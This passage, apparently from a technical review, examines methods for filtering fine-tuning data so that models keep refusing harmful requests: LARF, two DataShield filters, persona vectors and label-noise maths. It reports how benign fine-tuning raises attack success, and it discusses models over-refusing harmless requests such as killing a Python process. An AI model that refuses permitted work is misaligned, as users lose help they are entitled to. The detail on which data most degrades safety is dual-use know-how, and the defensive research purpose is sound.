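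It can be hard to decide what counts as a false alarm. If a filter deletes "How do I kill a Python process?" because the model is about to refuse it, the deletion is an error by any content label, but keeping thousands of such examples could weaken the model's refusals. Keeping a few is unlikely to do much harm and may teach the model to stop refusing harmless requests. If such examples make up a large part of the dataset, the developer should do a trial run and then measure how often the model refuses harmful requests.

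### Dual-use and disputed text

A question about how a piece of malware works may come from a security team or a criminal. The right label depends on what the person intends and is authorised to do, which is often unclear from the text.

Schwarz tested an easier version of this problem, in which the text reveals the purpose. Each of the 450 test pairs had a harmful request and a legitimate one on the same topic and in a similar form. On the main set of 70 pairs, the direction from ordinary to harmful prompts had an AUROC between 0.70 and 0.86 for the five models, compared with above 0.99 on AdvBench and XSTest. The thresholds that flagged almost none of XSTest's safe prompts flagged 69–99% of the legitimate requests and 94–100% of the harmful ones.

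Choosing new thresholds on the pairs helped only partly. The average of the error rates for missed harmful requests and flagged legitimate ones was still 23–33%. Within a pair, however, the harmful request scored higher 83–93% of the time. The direction evidently captured something about harm, but scores varied so much between topics that a legitimate question about malware could score higher than a harmful one about shoplifting.

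More flexible classifiers trained on the same broad data made the opposite error, flagging at most 21% of the legitimate requests but catching only 20–67% of the harmful ones. When Schwarz trained classifiers on labelled pairs instead, the AUROC on held-out pairs was at least 0.98, so the embeddings do contain the information needed to tell the two apart. But the projection score is computed without labels, and variation between topics tends to dominate v_1.

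Other examples are hard to label because people disagree about what is harmful. BeaverTails annotators, for instance, agreed on only 81.68% of safety labels. This disagreement lowers the AUROC of even a perfect filter.

If each annotator independently makes an error with probability e, two annotators disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, which happens with probability 2e(1 − e). A disagreement rate of 0.183 therefore gives e ≈ 0.10.

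Now let α be the share of examples labelled harmful that are really benign, and β the share of examples labelled benign that are really harmful. If the errors have nothing to do with the scores within each class, then

measured AUROC = ½ + (1 − α − β)(true AUROC − ½)

With α = β = 0.10, a perfect filter would have a measured AUROC of 0.90. SAFT's measured 0.69 would correspond to a true AUROC of about 0.73, so label noise accounts for only a small part of the gap between SAFT and a perfect filter.

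The problem is much worse for a developer who labels a random sample in which harm is rare. Out of 1,000 examples with π = 0.1, annotators with a 10% error rate would correctly label 90 of the 100 harmful examples as harmful, but they would also label 90 of the 900 benign examples as harmful. Half of the "harmful" labels would be wrong, and a perfect score would have a measured AUROC of 0.74. Having a second person check every example labelled harmful would remove most of these errors with little extra work.

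Real labeling errors are not independent of the score. Annotators make most of their mistakes on borderline examples, which tend to have middling scores, so these mistakes should lower a good filter's AUROC by less than the formula predicts. But annotators who share a misconception will agree with each other and still be wrong, and agreement figures don't measure those errors.

Schwarz checked whether doubtful labels had caused the poor results on the pairs. A language-model judge, given neither the labels nor the scores, classified 94.2% of the 900 requests the same way as their labels. Leaving out the pairs that it classified differently or could not classify changed no AUROC by more than about 0.02.

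### Why small changes in the threshold matter

Clearly harmful and clearly benign examples can leave a wide gap in the scores, where the exact value of τ hardly matters, but ambiguous examples fill that gap. Suppose 2,400 clearly benign examples score below 4 and 300 clearly harmful ones score above 36. If these were the whole dataset, any τ between 4 and 36 would remove the same 300 examples. Now suppose there are also 300 borderline examples, whose distances from the mean along v_1 are spread evenly between 2 and 6. With k = 1, their scores run from 4 to 36.

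| τ | Clearly harmful removed | Borderline removed | Total removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 300 | 225 | 525 |
| 16 | 300 | 150 | 450 |
| 25 | 300 | 75 | 375 |

All three thresholds handle the clear cases perfectly. What they decide is how much borderline data the model will train on.

A labelled sample of 100 would contain about ten of the borderline examples. If these were evenly spaced, their distances from the mean would be 0.4 apart, and there might be none between 4.0 and 4.4. Thresholds of 16 and 19.4 would then perform equally well on the sample, although they differ on 30 examples in the full dataset. The classes overlap far more in SAFT's data than in this example, so moving τ also changes how the filter classifies clear cases.

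### Four ways to handle borderline examples

The developer can pick a lower and an upper threshold around τ, delete the examples that score above the upper one, keep those that score below the lower one, and have people read the rest. In the table above, 150 examples score between 9 and 25, and one person could read them in an afternoon.

The band grows quickly when the classes overlap. In the earlier example with 300 harmful and 2,700 benign examples, whose average scores were 2 standard deviations apart, a band from τ = 1 to τ = 4 contains 859 examples, of which 111 are harmful. Reading all 859 at a minute each would take about 14 hours. If the reviewers made no errors, this would raise the number of harmful examples removed from 126 to 237 without deleting any more benign ones.

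No one appears to have tested such a band in a fine-tuning experiment. Reviewers will disagree more often inside the band than elsewhere. *CourtGuard* predicts that judges, human or automated, will disagree mainly over prompts that are "safe but sensitive". The developer should therefore decide in advance how to handle examples on which two reviewers disagree.

**Give borderline examples less weight.** Instead of deleting an example, the developer can multiply its training loss by a weight that falls from 1 at the lower threshold to 0 at the upper one:

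w_i = (τ_upper − s_i) / (τ_upper − τ_lower)

An example that scores 16 in a band from 9 to 25 gets a weight of 0.56. This weighting removes the sharp cut-off, so a small error in τ changes many weights slightly instead of changing which examples are kept.

The best evidence for weighting examples comes from Hu and colleagues, whose method did much better with weights than with safe answers alone. However, their method adjusts the weights during training according to the model's behaviour, whereas weights taken from a projection score would contain all of that score's errors. Harmful examples can still do damage at reduced weight, since a few hundred at full weight did most of the damage in experiments by Yang and colleagues. Weights are most useful when the borderline examples are valuable and mostly benign.

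The filter needs a separate score for the answer, because refusals to harmful questions are worth keeping and harmful instructions are worth removing even when the question looks innocent. A fine-tuning set already contains the answers, so a moderation model or judge can score them directly, provided it passes the earlier check on paired safe and unsafe answers.

A related experiment suggests that scoring both the prompt and the response can catch more harmful examples but also flag more harmless ones. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) studied diffusion language models, which fill in a whole answer over several passes instead of writing it from left to right. It trained one classifier on the model's hidden states for the prompt and another on those for the response, before the model had produced any text. Adding the response classifier to the prompt classifier detected more attacks but raised the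 refusal rate on XSTest's safe prompts from 12.2%, the same as the undefended model's, to 15.6%. These classifiers block requests to a deployed model and do not clean training data, so the evidence for filters is indirect.

**Reporting errors by kind of example** takes the least effort of the four options and has the strongest evidence. A single false-alarm rate depends on which benign examples are in the test set. In *Beyond the Prompt*, two other defences refused fewer than 1% of ordinary benign questions on average, but raised refusals of XSTest's safe prompts by 8 and 16 percentage points.

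Tuning can also shift errors from one kind of example to another. Mishra and colleagues tested a linear classifier on harmless instructions containing an alarming word or two and on harmless requests phrased like jailbreaks. They set the threshold so that the classifier flagged as many of the alarming-sounding instructions as the model itself refused. At that threshold, the classifier caught far more harmful prompts than the model did, but it also flagged 59% of the harmless jailbreak-style requests, while the model refused only 4% of them.

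A developer could label about 50 examples of each recognisable kind and report the share of each that the filter removes. This sample is large enough to distinguish a 5% removal rate from a 60% one. The developer cannot use labels to identify harmless text that weakens refusals, and has to measure that effect by fine-tuning a model and testing it on harmful requests.

### The cost of discarding borderline data

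Borderline examples are often the most informative in the set, which is a reason not to delete everything doubtful even when data is plentiful. A model learns where to stop refusing by training on harmless questions about medicines, weapons in history and computer security. If the filter removes these and keeps only recipes and small talk, fine-tuning gives the model no new evidence that such questions are acceptable. A model that already refuses too much will then probably continue to do so, and a filter that relies on that model's own tendency to refuse makes this more likely.

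There is little direct evidence on whether filtering makes a model refuse harmless requests, and Choi and colleagues did not report how often their filtered model did so. One of their sample answers is mildly encouraging. When asked how to prank someone with a toilet, the filtered model warned that such pranks can be messy, then suggested filling the toilet with balloons. Researchers could find out whether the filter itself made the model more reluctant to answer by running XSTest on the model before fine-tuning, after fine-tuning on all the data and after fine-tuning on the filtered data.

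## Building the subspace from labelled safe and unsafe examples

A developer with some labelled examples can use them to find the harmful direction instead of relying on v_1 to point towards harm. The developer takes a small reference set of safe and unsafe examples, computes a direction or a subspace from their embeddings, and scores each fine-tuning example by how closely it aligns with the unsafe side. The direction doesn't depend on the fine-tuning data, so a large group of Swahili or Python examples in that data can't change it.

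The simplest choice is the line from the safe average to the unsafe average:

s_i = ⟨z_i, u⟩, where u = (μ_unsafe − μ_safe) / ‖μ_unsafe − μ_safe‖

This score needs no squaring, because the labels show which end of the line is unsafe.

In the stretched ten-point example, benign variation turned v_1 vertical and the label-free filter failed. The difference between the two class averages is (5, 0), so a direction computed from labels is horizontal, and along it the harmful points score 5 while no benign point scores above 1. The direction can still be poor if there are very few labels. A developer who labels only the harmful point (5, 1) and the benign point (0, −4) gets a direction at 45 degrees, and the harmful point (5, −1) then gets the same score as the two benign points at (0, 4).

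| | Label-free score | Direction from labels |
|---|---|---|
| Needed beforehand | A rough idea of π, and a few labels for the settings | Examples of both classes, and more labels for the threshold |
| Harm it can miss | Harm that is rare or adds less variance than topic does | Harm unlike the reference examples |
| Benign data it can flag | Whatever is unusual in the dataset | Whatever shares the style, length or format of the unsafe references |
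| Sign of the direction | Arbitrary, so the score uses squares | Fixed by the labels |
| A dataset with no harm | Some examples still rank highest | All scores can be low |

Three recent filters start from a set of harmful requests and pair each request with both a refusal and a harmful answer. They compute their directions by subtracting the average embedding of one group from that of the other. Both groups contain the same requests, so the topics cancel and the difference between answering and refusing remains. The filters use these directions to find safety-degrading data, meaning examples that weaken a model's refusals even if their content is harmless. They were tested on ordinary instruction data without deliberately added harmful examples, so the tests don't measure what share of harmful examples the filters would catch.

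### Layer-Aware Representation Filtering

Li and colleagues call their method LARF. It first finds the layer with the most influence on refusals, then scores the data there:

1. Collect 110 harmless instructions with an alarming verb, such as "kill time", that a chat model may refuse.
2. Strengthen one layer by multiplying its attention and feed-forward weights by 1.1, and count the refusals. Weaken it by multiplying them by 0.9, and count again. Repeat with 1.2 and 0.8.
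3. Divide each difference in refusals by the size of the change, 0.1 or 0.2, and keep the larger result. Choose the layer where this number is highest, and restore the original weights.
4. Take 100 harmful instructions, five from each of 20 categories. At the chosen layer, average the last-token embeddings of the 100 refusals to get r_safe, and those of the 100 harmful answers to get r_unsafe.
5. Score each fine-tuning example by its cosine similarity to the two averages, and remove the examples with the highest scores:

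score_i = cos(r_i, r_unsafe) − cos(r_i, r_safe)

A cosine is the dot product of two vectors scaled to length 1, so the score equals the dot product of the scaled embedding with one fixed vector, the scaled unsafe average minus the scaled safe average. LARF is therefore a mean-difference filter that ignores the length of the embeddings.

The search started at layer 11 and selected layer 13 in Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, and layer 18 in Qwen2.5 7B. In Llama 3, strengthening layer 13 rather than weakening it changed the number of refusals, out of 110, by 37 at the smaller setting and 74 at the larger one. Li and colleagues also used each layer from 11 to 31 to select 1,000 Alpaca examples and fine-tuned Llama 3 on each set separately, and the set selected with layer 13 did the most damage.

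Training on the 1,000 lowest-scoring Alpaca examples lowered attack success on HarmBench from 3.5–9.5% before any fine-tuning to at most 0.5%, whereas training on the riskiest 1,000 examples raised it. With the lowest-scoring Dolly examples, attack success was 1.0–9.5%.

These sets are the extremes of the ranking, and removing part of a dataset has a much smaller effect. Li and colleagues took 10,000 examples each of code, medical questions and mathematics, removed 2,000 chosen either by LARF or at random, and trained the same three models on the rest. They measured attack success on DirectHarm4, a set of 400 harmful requests of the kinds that fine-tuned models tend to answer. The table gives averages over the models.

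| Training data | Random removal | LARF |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 26.7% | 21.3% |
| Medical questions | 22.0% | 19.8% |
| Mathematics | 19.8% | 19.3% |

With 400 requests, the standard error of a single 25% rate is about two points. The improvement on code is probably real, but the one on mathematics could easily be due to chance. Task performance stayed within a point of the random baseline. LARF scored Alpaca in half an hour on one GPU, while a method that compares gradients took three hours on four.

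### Projecting onto a compliance direction

Two teams published filters called *DataShield* in 2026. Junbo Zhang and colleagues, whose paper is on compliance, first asked what harmless fine-tuning changes inside a model. They computed two directions in Llama 3 8B. The harm direction separates harmful from harmless prompts, using the last token of the prompt. The compliance direction separates answers from refusals, using the average over the response tokens. The two directions were almost perpendicular in the middle layers.

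After fine-tuning on harmless data, the embeddings of harmful and harmless prompts still formed clearly separate groups, but those of harmful prompts had moved far along the compliance direction. Apparently the model could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones but had become more likely to answer them.

The filter measures how far each training example would push the model in that direction. It uses 100 harmful prompts, each with a harmful answer and a refusal:

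v = average embedding of the harmful answers − average embedding of the refusals

To choose a layer without experiments that alter the weights, Zhang and colleagues calculate the share of the variance along v that is due to the difference between answers and refusals. A share near 1 means that each group is compact and the two are far apart. The share was highest at layers 14, 14 and 19 in the three models for which LARF chose 13, 13 and 18. This difference may only reflect whether the layers are numbered from 0 or 1.

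With v scaled to length 1, the score is

s_i = ⟨h(training answer) − h(model's own answer), v⟩

where h is the average embedding over the response tokens. The subtraction matters because an answer that the model would have given anyway teaches it little. For the second term, the filter uses the cheaper substitute mentioned earlier, the embedding of the prompt's last token.

To support this shortcut, Zhang and colleagues compared the average scores of several datasets with GPT-4's ratings of how compliant the responses were. The correlation was above 0.9 in all three models. But some datasets contained refusals and others contained answers, so much of the correlation may come from the difference between the two. The correlation doesn't show that the shortcut ranks individual Alpaca answers correctly.

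The main experiment fine-tuned each model on 1,000 examples at a time. The table gives attack success on HarmBench in percent, as judged by Llama Guard 3.

| Model and data | Before | Random | Highest-risk, LARF | Highest-risk, DataShield | Lowest-risk, DataShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, Alpaca | 3.5 | 18.5 | 32.0 | 51.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, Dolly | 3.5 | 20.0 | 86.0 | 86.5 | 0.0 |
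| Llama 3.1 8B, Alpaca | 9.5 | 14.0 | 30.0 | 32.0 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Dolly | 9.5 | 13.0 | 77.0 | 85.0 | 1.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Alpaca | 6.5 | 9.0 | 24.5 | 23.5 | 0.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Dolly | 6.5 | 10.5 | 78.5 | 88.0 | 8.5 |

Both methods find very damaging examples, and DataShield does so slightly better in most rows. Absolute rates vary a lot between papers, so only comparisons within one paper mean much. For example, training Llama 3.1 on 1,000 random Dolly examples gave a rate of 13% here but 51% in Li and colleagues' experiments.

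Llama Guard 3 was a surprisingly good baseline for finding unsafe examples. Training on the 1,000 Dolly examples it rated most likely to be unsafe raised attack success to 84.5% in Llama 3 and 83.5% in Qwen2.5, but only to 38.0% in Llama 3.1. Some Dolly examples are mildly objectionable, such as one of DataShield's highest-risk examples, which explains how to fake a fever to skip school. Llama Guard was much worse at finding safe examples, since training on the 1,000 it rated least likely to be unsafe still gave attack success rates of 36.0–54.5%.

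In a more realistic test, Zhang and colleagues removed the riskiest 20% of 10,000 examples and trained on the rest. This table also gives attack success on HarmBench in percent:

| Model | Alpaca, no filter | Alpaca, LARF | Alpaca, DataShield | Dolly, no filter | Dolly, LARF | Dolly, DataShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 21.5 | 7.5 | 5.5 | 77.5 | 61.0 | 56.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47.5 | 18.0 | 14.5 | 80.0 | 52.0 | 37.5 |
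| Qwen2.5 7B | 51.5 | 18.5 | 12.5 | 83.5 | 54.0 | 48.0 |

Filtering Alpaca brought the models fairly close to their original safety, but the models trained on filtered Dolly still answered between a third and three fifths of the harmful requests. The test doesn't include a control that removes examples at random. One gradient baseline's results on Dolly are identical to the decimal for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, which suggests a copying error.

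### What these directions may really measure

The highest-scoring examples are mostly long answers, often formatted as lists. In LARF's top 1,000 from Alpaca, between 516 and 872 answers were written point by point, compared with an average of 276 per 1,000 in the dataset. The top-scoring answers averaged about 350 tokens, while the lowest-scoring averaged fewer than 50. DataShield's highest-risk examples from Dolly were also longer, and were largely brainstorming and open questions. Its lowest-risk examples were mainly classification and questions about a supplied text.

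Li and colleagues suggest that long, detailed answers disrupt a model's habit of responding to harmful requests with a short refusal. But the reference examples could produce the same pattern, because refusals are usually short and harmful instructions are usually long. The difference between their averages therefore probably includes length and format as well as compliance. Neither paper compares its filter with choosing the longest answers. A developer should add this baseline and use reference refusals and answers of similar length. Otherwise the filter may remove detailed answers in general, which are often the ones the developer most wants to keep.

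A compliance direction also can't tell a recipe from instructions for theft, because both are answers. The harm direction can help here:

| Example | Harm direction | Compliance direction |
|---|---|---|
| Recipe | Low | High |
| Refusal of a harmless request | Low | Low |
| Refusal of a harmful request | High | Low |
| Instructions for theft | High | High |

Zhang and colleagues plotted all four combinations along the two directions and found them clearly separated in Llama 3. They used the plot to understand the model rather than to filter data. A filter that removed only examples that scored high on both directions would keep refusals of harmful requests, which SAFT can't do reliably.

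### Persona vectors

The same calculation works for traits other than compliance. In 2025, Anthropic researchers introduced persona vectors, which are directions for character traits such as sycophancy, the habit of flattering or agreeing with the user. They proposed projecting training data onto these vectors to find examples that would strengthen an unwanted trait. Such examples may contain nothing that is harmful or that a model would refuse, so pairs of answers and refusals would be poor references for finding them.

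*Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) combines labels with principal components. A model answers questions in various roles, some honest and some deceptive or sycophantic. The method averages the embeddings over each role's answers, subtracts the average over all roles, and finds the principal components of the results. It then scores text either along the first component or along the difference between the deceptive and honest averages. If every role answers similar questions, averaging should remove much of the variation in topic that can distort v_1. The labels also take little effort to obtain, because they come from the instructions that assign the roles.

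### Safe and unsafe subspaces from three models

The other *DataShield* paper, by Zefeng Wu and colleagues, replaces the two averages with two subspaces and combines the scores of several models. The aim is to score a dataset once and reuse the result for models that took no part in the scoring. The source models are Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. For each of them, the method does the following:

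1. Run LARF's test with the 110 over-refusal prompts and keep the three layers that affect refusals most. In Llama 3 these are layers 13, 16 and 20.
2. Join the last-token embeddings from the three layers into one long vector and scale it to length 1.
3. Find the 16 main directions of 100 refusals to harmful requests. These form the safe subspace U_safe. Do the same with 100 harmful answers to get U_unsafe.
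4. For each fine-tuning example, calculate the share of its squared length that lies in each subspace, φ(h, U) = ‖UUᵀh‖² / ‖h‖².
5. Subtract the safe share from the unsafe share.

The final score is the average of this difference over the three source models. Each model keeps its own coordinates, so directions don't need to be matched between models. The labels determine which subspace counts as unsafe.

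The embeddings in step 3 are not centred, so the leading direction of each subspace lies close to the average of its reference set. Much of that average reflects what the embeddings of all texts have in common. Subtracting one share from the other removes most of this common part. To see what happens without the subtraction, Wu and colleagues removed 20% of Dolly using different scores. The table gives attack success on HarmBench in percent, this time with GPT-4o as the judge.

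| Score used for removal | Qwen3 4B | Phi-3 medium | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 42.5 | 78.5 | 38.4 |
| Random | 34.8 | 73.1 | 29.3 |
| Unsafe subspace only | 46.4 | 61.8 | 44.5 |
| Safe subspace only | 36.7 | 49.3 | 33.8 |
| Difference from the two averages | 28.5 | 35.6 | 21.3 |
| Difference between the subspaces | 16.1 | 25.2 | 11.6 |

Filtering with the unsafe subspace alone made two of the three models less safe than using no filter. A developer could easily make this mistake by collecting only harmful examples and looking for similar ones.

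The last two rows are probably not a clean comparison of subspaces and averages, despite the wide margin between them. The figures for the two averages match LARF's results elsewhere in the paper to the decimal. If they are LARF's results, the subspace method also uses three layers instead of one and combines several source models, so the margin doesn't show how much the subspaces contribute.

Across four target models, both datasets and two sets of harmful requests, average attack success was 48.0% without a filter, 42.4% after random removal, 24.9% with LARF and 15.1% with DataShield. GPT-4o still preferred the fine-tuned model's answers to the original model's 67.7% of the time, down from 68.1%. DataShield helped less on code, where attack success was 27–47% after it removed 20% of a dataset, compared with 38–58% after random removal.

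The source models often ranked different examples as risky. On average, the riskiest fifths picked by any two models overlapped by about 68% on Alpaca and 59% on Dolly, compared with 20% expected by chance. Combining models reduces the influence of one model's quirks. Adding a fourth source model made little further difference, lowering attack success on one benchmark from 13.4% to 13.1%.

### Masking parts of an answer

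Wu and colleagues also tested a filter that keeps every example but doesn't train the model on the riskiest parts of the answers. The method splits each answer at punctuation, line breaks and spaces, scores the segments, and masks the riskiest 20%. The masked words stay in the model's context but don't count toward the training loss.

Scoring segments is harder than scoring whole answers because an embedding also reflects the earlier text. If an answer mentions a bomb in its first line, later harmless words can keep a high score. The method therefore uses the change in score from one token to the next. Let q_t be the unsafe share minus the safe share at token t. The increase at that token is

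Δq_t = ½(q_t − q_{t−1})

and a segment's score is its largest increase, averaged over the source models. Using increases instead of raw scores lowered attack success on HarmBench from 14.1% to 9.4% in one comparison.

Masking gave an average attack success of 14.9%, almost the same as the 15.1% from removing whole examples. It is useful when a dataset has long answers with only a few risky passages. But it requires access to the training code, whereas a developer who removes whole examples can send the remaining data to any fine-tuning service.

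### Whether a few labels beat the label-free score

None of the three filtering papers compares its method with the label-free projection score. The closest evidence is Llorente-Saguer's comparison on small models, where a direction computed from labelled prompts ranked prompts much better than the top component of the benign prompts alone.

A calculation shows what to expect. The average of a small labelled sample differs from the true average partly by chance, and this error tilts the estimated direction away from δ. If T is the within-class variance added up over all directions, and the sample has n_b benign and n_h harmful examples, then the angle θ between the estimated and true directions satisfies roughly

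cos²θ ≈ Δ² / (Δ² + T(1/n_b + 1/n_h))

Suppose that both classes are bell-shaped with a variance of 1 in each of 100 directions, so T = 100, and that their averages are 2 apart. Ranking examples along the estimated direction then gives these results:

| Labelled examples | cos²θ | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful, 90 benign | 0.26 | 0.77 |
| 50 harmful, 50 benign | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| 500 harmful, 500 benign | 0.91 | 0.91 |
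| True direction known | 1 | 0.92 |

At π = 0.1, the label-free score can miss a gap of this size, and the alignment condition holds only when Δ is at least about 4.7. At a gap of 5, even 10 harmful and 90 benign labels give an AUROC above 0.99. In this model, the labels therefore work well whenever the label-free score has a guarantee, and also in many cases where it fails.

The calculation assumes that the labelled examples come from the dataset that needs filtering. References from a public collection can have a different δ and may differ in style from the fine-tuning set. The label-free score can also identify a group of harmful examples that the developer never thought to label, if the group is large and distinct enough. A sensible order is to filter with the labelled direction first, then read the remaining examples with the highest label-free scores.

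A linear probe, a classifier that learns a weight for each coordinate, can do better than the mean difference because it can ignore directions with large irrelevant variation. It also overfits more easily. With 100 examples and 4,096 coordinates, some probe will almost always separate the two classes perfectly, even if the labels are random. The mean difference is therefore a safer starting point when labels are scarce.

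### Do safe and unsafe text have separate subspaces?

*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* seems to undermine all of these filters, though most of its experiments concern weights. For five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, it used the top singular vectors of the weight change from safety training as a candidate safety subspace. It then fine-tuned the models on mathematics or harmful answers and kept only the part of the new weight change that lay in the subspace.

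The subspace preserved similar shares of the effects of harmful and mathematical training, whereas a subspace specific to safety should preserve much more of the effect of harmful training. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, keeping the top quarter of the directions retained 46% of the increase in harmfulness and 43% of the gain in mathematical accuracy, compared with 20% and 21% for a random quarter. In the reverse test, harmful answers were mixed into the mathematics data and the part of the weight change in the subspace was removed. Harmfulness and accuracy then fell together.

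The experiments on activations used 5,000 prompts from each of three datasets, one of mathematics and two of harmful text. For each dataset, the paper found the singular vectors that hold most of the squared length of the embeddings, then measured how far the resulting subspaces overlap:

overlap = ‖Q_AᵀQ_B‖² / min(k_A, k_B)

Q_A and Q_B hold the k_A and k_B singular vectors of the two datasets, and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The overlap is 0 for perpendicular subspaces and 1 when one contains the other. The subspaces for mathematics and harmful text overlapped more than expected by chance, and in some models they overlapped more than the subspaces for the two harmful datasets did.

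Harmful and harmless examples may still be separable despite this result, because overlap measures whether two groups vary along the same directions, not where the groups lie on them. In the stretched ten-point example, the benign and harmful points each span the whole plane, so the overlap is 1, but a vertical line at 3 still separates them perfectly. The paper didn't train a classifier on the activations, and its appendix accepts that a direction can strongly affect refusals in one model on one set of prompts. The paper disputes the stronger claim that some stable subspace encodes only safety, which would let a developer edit it without side effects.

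Data filters only rank examples, so they don't depend on that claim. But the overlap explains why similarity to harmful text is a bad score by itself, since harmful text largely shares its main directions with text in general. This fits the poor results of Wu and colleagues' unsafe-only filter. The weight experiments arguably strengthen the case for filtering before training, since they suggest that a developer can't easily remove the harmful part of a weight change afterwards.

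### How long a subspace stays valid

Fine-tuning changes a model's embeddings, so a direction computed before training may not suit the model afterwards. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) tested this on three guard models (also called moderation models). They fine-tuned each one on 2,000 harmless Alpaca examples and compared its embeddings of 40 harmful and 40 benign prompts before and after.

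| | Granite Guardian 2B | LlamaGuard 3 8B | WildGuard 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts refused | 85% → 0% | 5% → 15% | 35% → 5% |
| Distance between harmful and benign averages | 12.2 → 0.0 | 12.3 → 10.0 | 11.0 → 7.9 |
| Cosine similarity of embeddings to the originals | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.30 |

Hossain and colleagues attribute Granite Guardian's collapse to its safety information being concentrated in a few directions, which makes it easy to damage. The exact zeros call for caution because they mean that the harmful and benign averages coincide completely, which a failed training run or a numerical error could also cause. The refusal rates come from a keyword search on only 20 prompts, a poor test for guard models because they normally give a verdict instead of a refusal. WildGuard's decline has better support, since its attack success rate over four benchmarks rose from 9.2% to 17.1%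 with another model as the judge.

LlamaGuard and WildGuard, the two partial failures, kept 81% and 72% of the distance between their class averages, so harmful and benign prompts may still be separable. But their new embeddings point 83 and 73 degrees away from the old ones (cosines of 0.12 and 0.30). Reusing a stored mean and threshold could therefore give meaningless scores, even if a direction recomputed from the same 80 prompts would work.

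Other evidence suggests that some directions last a long time. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that persona vectors from early in pretraining could still steer the finished model. But steering is a less strict test than filtering, because a vector can still push behaviour the right way when the scores along it have shifted too much for an old threshold to work.

The easiest solution is to keep an unchanged copy of the scoring model and use it for every dataset. The stored mean, directions and threshold then remain compatible with its embeddings, even as the target model changes during training. Wu and colleagues' results suggest that this can work, since their scores came from models other than the ones they fine-tuned. It is less clear whether the old model's scores still identify the most damaging examples after several rounds of fine-tuning the target model.

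A developer who prefers to score with the latest version of the model should recompute the direction each time, which takes only a few hundred forward passes. They should then compare the old and new directions on labelled examples that were not used to compute either. New kinds of harm also require new reference examples, even if the scoring model stays the same.
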